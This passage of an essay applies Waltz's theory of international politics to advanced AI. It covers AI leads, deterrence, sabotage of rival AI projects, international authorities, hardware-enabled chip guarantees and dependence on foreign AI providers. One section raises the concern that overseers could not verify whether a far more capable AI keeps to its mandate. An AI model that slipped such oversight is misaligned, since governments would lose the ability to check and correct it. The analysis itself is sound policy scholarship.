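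Whether the feedback widens a lead depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that an AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, that each doubling makes later research twice as fast, and that each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes under 7, and later ones keep getting shorter. Suppose also that a rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, its AI is about 1.5 times as capable as the rival's. When it completes its tenth, after about 45 months, its AI is about 17 times as capable, although the rival is still six months behind.

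If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. By the end of the third, a six-month lead is worth only about 14%. So the same lead could be close to decisive or of little use, and we can't tell which from recent gaps between models. In practice, the rival might also catch up by copying, or fall further behind because it lacks chips.

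Even a large lead in AI research would take time to become national power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and methods of work. On this view, rivals would have years to adapt while the leading state's hospitals, factories and ministries were still learning to use its inventions.

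This is a good reason to doubt that economic dominance would come suddenly, but a weaker reason to rule out a sudden military advantage, since a state can launch a cyberattack without first changing every factory. But armed forces still have to test, buy and learn to use most new weapons, and a leading state that skipped those steps would risk its survival on systems nobody had tried in war.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter the leader?

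*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon to destroy a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise their nuclear forces, which would let it decide their fate.

The second would be extremely difficult. Suppose a rival has 100 missile launchers, each able to destroy a city, and the leader wants a 90% chance of destroying them all. If the strikes succeed or fail independently, each needs about a 99.9% chance of success. Patell and Guest (2026) similarly point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that to have a decisive strategic advantage, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions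 at once. They think it is not at all clear that any state could do this.

The assumption of independence may not hold, however, because an attack on the rival's command network might disable many launchers at once. The leader would then not need 100 separate successes. *Superintelligence Strategy* also raises the possibility that AI could generate deceptions elaborate enough to confuse a government about what was happening. The rival could respond by giving submarine commanders more authority to fire on their own, which would make its deterrent harder to disable but also make an accidental war more likely.

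Subnuclear dominance is a more serious problem for balancing because nuclear threats are less credible when the stakes are lower. A government would probably retaliate if an enemy destroyed its capital, but it might not start a nuclear war over a long blackout, knowing that its own cities would be destroyed in return. The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on infrastructure, but an adversary could reasonably wonder whether it would carry out the threat.

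Nuclear weapons therefore do more to preserve anarchy than to preserve the number of great powers, because a rival with a secure arsenal could refuse to be governed even after losing its foreign influence and most of its relative wealth.

### Could rivals sabotage the leader's AI?

A rival that feared losing its deterrent might act before the leader's AI was ready. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a condition they call **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction** (MAIM), in which a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The term is an analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

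Rivals would have reason to sabotage a state's bid for dominance through AI, because the state could threaten their survival if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, and they claim that the resulting deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, put AI facilities far from population centres and allow some transparency into data centres.

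A rival could balance against the leading state through sabotage, which would set the leader back without requiring the rival to match it. But relying on sabotage has several problems.

First, the rival has to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas AI progress is gradual and hard to measure. A rival that waits for proof that a project is dangerous may act too late, but one that acts on suspicion may attack an ordinary commercial system. Transparency would help, but the leader might fear that inspectors would steal its methods or identify targets for a later attack.

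Second, sabotage may only delay an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer could similarly restart a training run from a saved copy, spread its work across more sites and improve its security. Destroyed buildings would take longer to replace, but the researchers would still know how to build the system.

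The third difficulty is that the leader might retaliate. Under MAD, each side can stay safe by not attacking, because the threat is only of retaliation. MAIM instead threatens an attack to stop something the leader may regard as research on its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as a precedent for such preventive action. The case is also a precedent for restraint, because the United States held back and China tested a bomb in 1964.

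Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it more likely. Covert sabotage seems much more plausible than bombing, because a government can deny it and limit the damage. For the same reasons, it is less likely to stop a determined leading state permanently.

### Could rivals ally or catch up?

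An alliance against an AI leader would face the same difficulty as the alliances against Qin. The leader could offer each member chips, protection, or cheap access to its AI in return for staying out. A small state might sensibly accept, especially if it expected the leader to win anyway.

Combining AI programmes is also harder than combining armies. Ten allies could pool their chips, data and researchers, but they would have to agree on who controlled the resulting system. If one member built it, the others might only have exchanged one potential hegemon for another. Alliances could be more effective at denying the leader what it needs than at building a rival system. Several countries provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, so a coalition that included them could slow the leader down without having a frontier model of its own. Most of those countries are American allies, so this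 option would be more useful against China than against the United States.

A state that copies the leader's AI doesn't have to trust allies. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. A spy who steals a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, saves the rival the cost of training it. The rival still needs chips to run the model, and it must steal again whenever the leader makes a large improvement. If the leader improved its models every few weeks, a stolen model that took six months to put to use would be badly outdated by then.

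A leading state would need tight security to prevent copying. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights, mainly to keep AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The same measures could also prolong one state's lead by making it harder for rival states to catch up.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Some of these responses could start a war, so the leading state has reason to persuade its rivals that such responses are unnecessary. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show **restraint**, by which they mean deciding not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Their term for using AI to destroy another country's independence is "trampling".

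Promises face two problems here. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a decisive advantage could be so valuable that a government with aggressive aims would do almost anything to appear peaceful until it had one. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government might be sincere today and change its mind later, either because new people take office or because the same people come to like the idea of dominance once it is within reach.

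A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated the world might not need their cooperation.

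They therefore also consider **foreclosure guarantees**, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible instead of merely deterring it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had a similar purpose. It strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each country would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. But it allowed either side to withdraw, and the United States did in 2002. An AI guarantee would have to be harder to reverse, and Patell and Guest's most ambitious ideas depend on technology that does not yet exist.

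Reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure what the leader can do. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would get it if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The rival's risk of being trampled, by its own estimate, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If American restraint cut the chance of misuse from 50% to 25%, the overall risk would fall to 5%. That might be enough to avert a preventive war, even if the rival still did not trust the United States. A promise of restraint might not have to last forever, because the rival could expect to catch up eventually.

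The United States would also have to reassure others about its companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A promise covering only the Pentagon might not reassure China if Chinese leaders expected Washington to take over a private company's AI in a crisis.

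Successful reassurance could make it easier for the leading state to become the only great power, because a rival that felt safe might spend less on catching up and give up plans for sabotage. Governments that care most about avoiding war might accept that outcome, but those that care most about keeping their rank would have reason to keep balancing against the leading state even if they believed its promises.

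## Would an international authority over AI end anarchy?

States could also set up an authority over AI by agreement, without one of them overpowering the rest. Waltz doubts that international organisations can do much on their own. He writes in *Theory of International Politics* (p. 88) that the effective ones acquire some of the attributes and capabilities of states, while the others soon prove unable to do anything important unless the main states support or at least tolerate it. His example of an effective one is the papacy under Innocent III, who became pope in 1198. Innocent ruled territory in central Italy and taxed the clergy across Europe. In 1213 King John of England surrendered his kingdom to him and received it back as a vassal, though John gave in partly because the king of France was preparing to invade.

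Waltz's remark suggests four questions to ask about any proposed body:

1. Can it compel a great power to obey?
2. Does it command forces and funds of its own?
3. Can its members leave?
4. Does it protect the states it disarms?

The most important questions are whether an international authority can compel states to obey it and whether it takes over responsibility for their defence, because hierarchy in Waltz's sense requires both. Whether it has its own resources and whether members can leave help to show if its authority is its own or can be withdrawn by its members.

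### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the American government in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the world's nuclear production, from uranium mines onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch wanted violators to face certain punishment that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

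The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps, since it would have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and he refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union did not consent.

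If Moscow had agreed, the authority would have had its own mines, plants and staff, but no army. To punish the Soviet Union for seizing a plant, the United States and its allies would have had to go to war. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study behind the plan, therefore recommended maintaining a balance of power by spreading the plants across several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning and could turn to the plants on theirs.

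The authority also would not have protected anyone from invasion. The Soviet Union would have kept its large army and the United States its navy and air force, and their neighbours would still have had to defend themselves. So even a fully successful Baruch Plan would have left anarchy in place on Waltz's criterion, though with an unusually powerful agency in charge of one industry.

Such hopes predate the atomic bomb. In 1932 France proposed that states put their heaviest bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations, but the proposal was never adopted. Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* covers aviation and atomic energy in the search for peace between 1920 and 1950. *Silicon Sovereigns*, an essay on AI and international law, reviews it along with two other books.

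### Inspectors and a joint project

Most proposals for governing AI are weaker than Baruch's. The usual model for an inspection agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its members fund it, and it can only report violations to the Security Council, where the strongest states have vetoes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most countries to accept these inspections, but a state can leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An agency that inspected data centres on the same terms could not compel states to comply, would depend on them for resources and could not protect them, and its members could leave.

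Such an agency might still prevent a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and finds four kinds of situation:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states find it rational to pause.
- In "Trust", both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each is afraid of pausing while the other races ahead.
- In "Preemption", each fears its rival's head start more than it fears a catastrophe, so both race even if they expect the race to end in ruin.
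- In "Subversion", the positions of the frontrunner and its rival are asymmetric.

Inspectors would help most in the Trust case, where the obstacle is doubt about what the other side is doing. In Safe Harmony, the two states hardly need them. In Preemption, inspectors would not help, because a state would race even if it knew its rival had paused. Preventing the race would require changing what the states stood to gain or lose, which an authority able to punish both of them could do. But governments that fear each other this much are also the least likely to give anyone that power.

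A joint project would go further than inspection. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, while its members ban such work everywhere else. People often compare joint projects to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which has its own staff and machines. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983 without endangering anyone, but leaving a consortium that possessed superintelligence would be much more serious, both for the state that left and for those that stayed.

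Whether the consortium ended anarchy would depend on who could actually use its AI. If the host country's soldiers guarded the building and could seize the system, the other members would have helped give that country a decisive strategic advantage. If the consortium's staff could defend the system themselves and use it against any member, including the host, the consortium could compel a great power and would have acquired the attributes of a state in the way Waltz describes. If it also took responsibility for its members' safety, the change from anarchy to hierarchy would be complete.

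*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent authority with a constitutional mandate limited to a specific domain. The proposed concept explicitly excludes world government. National and local governments would stay democratic, keep nearly all their functions and periodically decide whether to renew the arrangement. The paper does not claim that the arrangement is feasible or desirable.

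On Waltz's test, even an authority with a narrow mandate could end anarchy, depending on what the mandate covers. An authority that only warned of pandemics would leave states to defend themselves, but one that controlled every AI weapon might not. The right to end the arrangement could also become useless. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* finds that existing institutions stay accountable through such things as overseers who can evaluate what they are shown and consequences that officials take seriously. These mechanisms work when the overseers and those they oversee have roughly comparable abilities. If governments could not tell whether a far more capable AI was keeping to its mandate, they would be voting to renew it more or less blindly.

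### Guarantees built into chips

States that distrust both each other and a central authority might prefer to rely on hardware. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and guarantee what it would do in future. For instance, it might stop the chip from being used in a training run that broke an agreed rule.

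The scheme would need an international body to set a standard design, oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors from each major bloc might work at the factories. If the blocs did not trust a common design, each chip could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock down whenever their outputs differed.

Random testing could catch tampering, but mainly when many chips are compromised. If testers examine one chip in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 compromised chips and under 10% for 100. Aarne and Petrie add other safeguards, such as assigning chips to customers at random so that a cheat cannot reliably buy a compromised batch. A secret project to train a powerful model would need many chips, so it would run a considerable risk of discovery,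 but stealing an existing model might take only one compromised device.

The international body itself could do little to constrain a great power. Aarne and Petrie expect member states' intelligence agencies to look for cheating, and the threat of retaliation by member states to deter it. A government could also leave the scheme by building its own chip factories outside it, if it had the technology and was willing to accept the consequences.

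Yet the chips complicate Waltz's dichotomy a little, because they could stop a state from doing something without anyone giving an order. Aarne and Petrie discuss agreements in which the chips enforce a set of rules, and changing the rules would take consensus among designated approvers or a supermajority. With a consensus requirement, neither the United States nor China could rewrite the rules for the other's chips, so both would be bound by the rules without either being in command. But the restraint would cover only computing, and a state whose chips complied perfectly with the rules would still need an army, so the system would remain anarchic.

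### What existed in late 2026

The actual arrangements of late 2026 were much weaker. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Dialogue can produce useful agreements, as when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. But a dialogue gives nobody authority over either government, and either can withdraw.

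Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as self-policing. The accord is voluntary and concerns relations between a government and companies, most of them American. Even a binding version would have been domestic regulation and would not have changed the ordering principle among states.

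Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that want to sell in Europe, but not to the American or Chinese government, and the EU's AI Act exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

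### Is the European Union a hierarchy?

The EU's relationship with its own members is much harder to describe as anarchy. In trade, competition and many other areas, it looks a lot like command and obedience. EU law takes precedence over national law, and the EU can make a reluctant government pay. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

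The EU has little power to use force. It has no army, its budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, and its foreign and defence policy generally requires unanimity. Most members rely on NATO for their defence, and therefore partly on the United States, while France keeps its own nuclear weapons. Britain left in 2020 after difficult negotiations but without a war. By contrast, when eleven American states tried to leave their union in 1861, the federal government fought to keep them in.

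The EU therefore has much of the authority of a state but little of the responsibility for protection. Waltz separates domestic from international politics by who deals with violence, so by his criterion the EU is anarchic, though only barely. Someone who cared mainly about who makes the laws could reasonably conclude the opposite.

In his 2000 article, Waltz writes that the EU has the population, resources and technology to be a great power but lacks the organisation and collective will to use them. If it united its armed forces under one government, its members would no longer live in anarchy with one another, but the world would still be anarchic, with one more great power in it. An AI authority confined to a group of allies would also leave the world anarchic, however much power its members gave it.

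### Has AI made world government affordable?

Waltz argues on pages 111 and 112 of *Theory of International Politics* that an attempt at world government would fail. He thinks states have so little in common that an emerging central authority could not raise the resources to unite and manage them. The prospect of a world government would also encourage states to prepare for a world civil war.

States would not entrust their safety to a central authority that could not protect them, so it would have to be stronger than the most dangerous of them. But the stronger it became, the more reason each state would have to try to control it, or at least to stop its rivals from doing so, even by going to war.

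AI might make a central authority cheaper to run. FAI's *AI and Leviathan Part III* explains that the costs of bargaining, finding information, monitoring and enforcement shape institutions, and predicts that near-term AI will change these costs dramatically. The savings could be large in surveillance, for example. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million, or about one for every 180 people. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million employees. If AI could read the messages and watch the camera footage, a much smaller staff might be enough. AI could also translate, process taxes and inspect chip factories.

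National governments would also benefit from these savings. China and the United States could use the same tools to strengthen their hold on their own populations, and they already have the police forces, tax offices and courts that a new central authority would lack. Cheap surveillance also requires access to phones, cameras and networks inside every country. The central authority could get that access to a great power's networks only if that power granted it or lost a war. FAI predicts that AI will strain governments that adapt slowly, which is a discouraging sign for an institution that would be starting from nothing.

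AI therefore weakens Waltz's point about resources without refuting it. It could do much more to help a world government survive than to help anyone create one. A narrow authority over AI would benefit more from the technology than a world government would, because it would have to monitor a limited number of chip factories and large data centres instead of eight billion people.

Advanced AI would probably increase the danger of civil war over a world government. If AI made a tyranny nearly impossible to overthrow, whoever took control of that government might never have to give it up. A great power that expected its enemies to run it would have strong reasons to fight before it was established, because resistance might be hopeless afterwards.

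States may be able to avoid this if they act early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever "wins the race" to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While neither knows who will win, both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The expected shares are equal, but the guaranteed one is worth more to a government that values survival much more than supremacy. For example, if the value of a share rises with its square root and total control is worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20.

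The same idea could apply to a world authority, since states might find it easier to agree on a fair constitution before they know who will dominate. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share once it had superintelligence. Someone or something would then have to compel a great power to keep the agreement, when doing so would be hardest.

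Some advocates think the need for world government is now so great that it will come about. CWPS (2025), which argues for a world federation, calls it "a practical near-inevitability". Dafoe, more cautiously, thinks that strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary to avoid the greatest risks of great-power competition, but that building them would be an unprecedented challenge. Waltz answered arguments from need by saying that "necessities do not create possibilities". Even if the world needs a government, there may be nobody able to build one.

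### Wendt's world state

Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist known for arguing that shared ideas shape what states want, tries to supply the missing mechanism in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that anarchy will eventually lead to its own end. Individuals and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will fight for this if they have to. Military technology makes those fights more and more destructive, until even strong states lose too much by denying recognition to weaker ones. Wendt expects this to lead from a bare system of states, through a society with common rules, to collective security and finally to a world state with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence.

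Members of Wendt's world state could keep their own armed forces, as long as they had a binding procedure for using them together against an aggressor and no longer had the right to go to war on their own. This arrangement would still end anarchy by Waltz's criterion, because the members would have to obey a common authority responsible for their protection.

Wendt's mechanism improves on simply saying that the world needs a government. But its strongest element, destructive technology, has been available since 1945, and the nuclear powers have mostly used it to deter one another. Deterrence lets them live with the danger instead of uniting to remove it. Wendt could fairly reply that eighty years is a short time, but that reply also makes his prediction very hard to test.

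AI could make Wendt's world state more or less likely. If it put terrible weapons within reach of many small states and groups, the strong would have more reason to take their grievances seriously, as Wendt expects. If it gave one state a reliable defence against everyone else, the weak could no longer punish that state for disrespecting them. The dominant state might then rule them or ignore them, and neither outcome would be a world state based on mutual recognition.

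### Negarchy as a third principle

Deudney's alternative to a world ruler rests on a third ordering principle, which he calls **negarchy**. In a negarchy, the units restrain one another through common institutions to prevent both anarchy and hierarchy.

Deudney's main historical case, in *The Philadelphian System* (1995), is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states had given up separate foreign policies, but they kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. The federal government had authority over South Carolina but still had to bargain with it when the state declared a federal tariff void within its borders in 1832. President Jackson threatened to use force, and the crisis ended the next year when Congress lowered the tariff and South Carolina backed down.

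Waltz would presumably call this a mixture of his two principles rather than a third. Deudney's best reply is that it produced different behaviour. For about seventy years the American states did little to arm against one another, though separate countries with long land borders might have, and they did not simply take orders from the capital either. That seems a good reason to give the arrangement its own name. But the system broke down, in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, when Southern leaders feared that they had lost control of the federal government for good. This is very close to the struggle over the central government that Waltz predicts.

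In 2024 Deudney and Devanshu Singh wrote about superintelligence in *Isonomia Quarterly*. Under the idea of negarchy, no one, including a world authority, should have unchecked control of such a system. The double-processor chips come close to meeting that standard. If an AI chip ran only when security processors from both blocs agreed, the hardware would give each bloc a veto over the other, and neither would have to trust an international official.

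In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr proposes a looser version that would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Two governments could begin this without creating a new institution, so it would remain ordinary cooperation under anarchy. Deudney's third principle would apply only if the restraints still bound a government that had changed its mind.

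Mutual restraint is hard to maintain with AI because it works only while each side can block the other, and a state that obtained a decisive strategic advantage could disregard the veto or replace the chips. A negarchy over AI would therefore have to be in place before any state had such an advantage, and cover enough computing power to prevent a state from gaining one in secret.

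## Could AI give states different functions?

AI might also lead some states to leave whole tasks of government to other states, which would change how states are arranged without creating any authority over them. This would concern the second part of Waltz's definition, functional differentiation. Waltz drops this part for international politics because he thinks anarchy keeps states alike.

### What makes states alike

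When Waltz calls states "like units", on pages 93 to 97 of *Theory of International Politics*, he means that they have the same tasks of government, not that they sell the same products. He connects this likeness to sovereignty, writing that a sovereign state "decides for itself how it will cope with its internal and external problems". Such a state may ask for help and make promises in return, and it may have very few good options. Finland stayed out of NATO during the Cold War largely because it feared the Soviet reaction, but the decision was Finland's. When its government judged the risks differently, it applied to join and became a member in 2023.

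Waltz argues on pages 104 to 107 that anarchy preserves this likeness, and he starts by contrasting it with life inside a state. Iowa grows maize and Michigan builds cars, and neither keeps an army in case the other stops deliveries, because both are under a federal government. Countries have no such protection. If they specialise, they have to trust their suppliers, and a trade that benefits both sides can still be dangerous if one side gains more and spends the difference on weapons. Waltz therefore expects states to give up some wealth for safety, and to try either to control what they depend on or to depend on it less.

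How much wealth states should give up for self-sufficiency depends on what is at stake. Suppose that buying AI abroad saves a country 2% of its income each year, but losing access would cost it 20%. If *p* is the yearly chance of losing access, buying is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × 2 > *p* × 20, or when *p* is below about 9%. If losing access might mean losing a war, and the country values that loss at 200% of a year's income, the limit falls to about 1%. Waltz's argument is therefore much stronger for defence than for accounting software.

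### Medieval Europe

Ruggie tests Waltz's reasoning against medieval Europe, which Waltz regards as anarchic. He borrows the example of a king of France who might write on the same day to three rulers. The count of Flanders was his unruly vassal. The count of Luxembourg was a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who also received a yearly pension from the French king. The king of Sicily was a sovereign who belonged to the French royal house. Cities, merchant leagues and universities also counted as legitimate political actors for some purposes.

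Ruggie's main complaint is that Waltz misunderstood the sociological term "differentiation", which concerns what separates units from one another, not how much they differ. Medieval rulers held overlapping and incomplete rights over the same land, while modern states claim exclusive authority inside their borders, much as a private landowner can keep everyone else out. Both systems were anarchic, and a different distribution of capabilities can't explain the contrast, so Ruggie concludes that the second part of Waltz's definition "does not drop out". He also thinks a future system could differ from the modern one in this respect.

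Waltz responded to his critics in *Reflections on Theory of International Politics* (1986). The answer that best fits his theory is that rulers' ways of holding land and authority are facts about the units, not the structure, however much they matter. He could add that competition takes time to make units alike. The Hanseatic League, a union of trading towns, defeated the king of Denmark in 1370 but lost ground to territorial states and held its last assembly in 1669. Markus Fischer also supports Waltz in *Feudal Europe, 800–1300* (1992), arguing that feudal lords talked about Christian community but behaved much like states, seizing land and allying against rivals.

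These answers support only part of the argument. Fischer's evidence is about how units behaved, and a bishop and a league of merchants can both fight for territory while performing quite different functions. If a process takes several centuries to make units alike, they also remain different for a long time. It seems better to say that anarchy pushes units to become alike but does not guarantee that they will.

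In *The Logic of Anarchy*, Buzan, Jones and Little treat functional differentiation as a separate variable, so an anarchic system can contain either like or unlike units. They regard a lasting anarchy of unlike units, which would be a counterexample to Waltz's theory, as one of the structures a theory should be able to describe.

### Do the great powers already have their own function?

Donnelly (2023), in *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities*, finds an exception in Waltz's own work. Waltz emphasises that great powers help to manage the international system in ways that lesser powers do not, and Donnelly counts this management as a distinct function. Waltz also writes that great powers are more likely to act "for the sake of the system" when they are few and far stronger than other states.

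Waltz could say that great powers manage international affairs because they are strong and have a lot to lose, and that nobody appointed them. The managerial role would then be a result of the distribution of capabilities. We can test this by checking whether the role outlasts the strength. Britain and France have kept their permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council since 1945, although Germany and Japan, which have no permanent seats, now have larger economies. That supports Donnelly, since the privilege seems to rest on a rule as well as on power. *Rethinking political structures* (Donnelly, 2009) proposes an alternative framework that accounts for this through "unit differentiation", which gives certain types of actors a privileged status.

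The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. States could create a similar division of labour over AI through a treaty that allowed only the United States and China to build superintelligence and made them responsible for stopping everyone else. Donnelly could call that a functional difference between states. Waltz would more likely see two great powers using their strength, since other governments could still leave the treaty, though at considerable risk.

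### The chip supply chain

AI chip production looks like a division of labour between states. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines that rely on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's most advanced chips, many of them to American designs.

But the specialists in the chip supply chain are companies. The Dutch government collects taxes, runs courts and maintains armed forces, as it did before ASML existed, and Taiwan's government does the same. Saudi Arabia's reliance on oil did not give its government different functions from Norway's or Japan's. The supply chain has therefore not differentiated states by function in Waltz's sense, and his critics have little reason to disagree.

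The supply chain fits less well with Waltz's prediction that states avoid dependence. He expects large countries to be the least dependent, because they do more of their business at home. Yet the United States, the world's largest economy, came to rely on factories in Taiwan, which China claims. Companies created this dependence over several decades, mostly when war over the island seemed unlikely, and no government chose it as a whole.

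Governments have since behaved more as Waltz would expect. In 2022 the United States set aside about $39 billion to subsidise chip-making at home, and in 2024 China set up a third state investment fund, worth 344 billion yuan, for its own chip industry. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence that ASML needed to sell its most advanced machines to China, which gave Beijing another reason to develop machines of its own.

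Specialising can also make a state safer, which Waltz tends to overlook in his argument. Some Taiwanese describe the chip industry as a "silicon shield", because other countries might defend the island to protect their supply. This protection would weaken if those countries could make enough advanced chips themselves, and TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona. Taiwan also imports nearly all its energy, so a blockade could shut down its factories.

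### States that rent their AI

A country that rents all its AI from a foreign provider might be much more exposed to a cutoff than one that imports chips, because imported chips keep working after the supplier stops selling. If the country's tax office, hospitals and courts could no longer function without the provider's systems, the provider's government could do enormous damage by ordering the provider to end the service.

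On Waltz's account, the country would still be sovereign if it set its own taxes, made its own laws and could hire another provider, even if changing providers were slow and painful. A state can have bad options and still be sovereign, but it becomes subordinate when someone else acquires the right to decide for it.

Under the Pangkor Treaty of 1874, for example, the Sultan of Perak, in what is now Malaysia, accepted a British official called a Resident. He had to ask for the Resident's advice and act on it in all matters except Malay religion and custom. He kept his throne but no longer decided for himself how to cope with most of Perak's problems.

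AI could make this line harder to draw. Ministers who cannot follow a foreign system's reasoning might accept its recommendations every time, although no treaty obliges them to. They would still formally make the decisions, but the provider could influence them by adjusting the system. The best test is probably what happens when they refuse. They have an influential adviser if they can reject the advice and face only the consequences of a worse policy, but something much closer to a Resident if the provider's government can overrule them.

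Ruggie finds Waltz's definition of sovereignty unhelpful. He sees sovereignty as a principle that legitimates a system of separate states, each with exclusive authority over its own territory. He compares it with private property, which governments tax and regulate without abolishing. Heavy foreign influence likewise need not abolish sovereignty. A country that rents all its AI could keep its borders and its seat in the United Nations, and other governments would still need its permission to send in their police.

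On Ruggie's reading, the return of overlapping authority would be the more interesting development. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the authorities require American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Data that such a provider holds in Frankfurt can therefore fall under German and American law at once. Estonia has taken a more traditional approach, keeping copies of important government data in a Luxembourg data centre with protections like those of an embassy. Ruggie regards the embassy's special status as a product of exclusive territory, because states that had divided up political space needed small exceptions to communicate.

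If several governments routinely held authority over the same data centres and AI systems, the principle separating states would start to resemble the medieval one. The current overlap is far narrower, and governments still argue about it as an exception to territorial authority.

### States defended by another state's AI

Waltz's expectation that states will avoid dependence should be most reliable in defence, but even there states already accept a lot of dependence. Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. British engineers build the warheads, and the Prime Minister decides whether to launch. The United States could make the force hard to sustain over several years, but it has no right to order or forbid a launch.

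Dependence can also have faster effects. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and started again after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. Ukraine was under severe pressure, but its government still commanded its army and could have refused the proposal and kept fighting with less information.

AI could give a supplier greater control than either example. If a state's air defences ran on a model hosted in another country, the supplier could switch them off within seconds. It could also change which aircraft they classified as hostile, perhaps without the customer noticing. The state might keep its defence ministry, budget and thousands of officers while the supplier made the decisions that mattered in a war.

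A few very small states have openly given up their own defence. The Marshall Islands joined the United Nations in 1991, but an agreement with the United States makes Washington responsible for its defence and requires it to avoid actions that Washington considers incompatible with that responsibility. Waltz can set this case aside because he defines structure by the major states, and the Marshall Islands has only about 40,000 people. He could not so easily set aside countries the size of Japan or Poland if AI put them in the same position.

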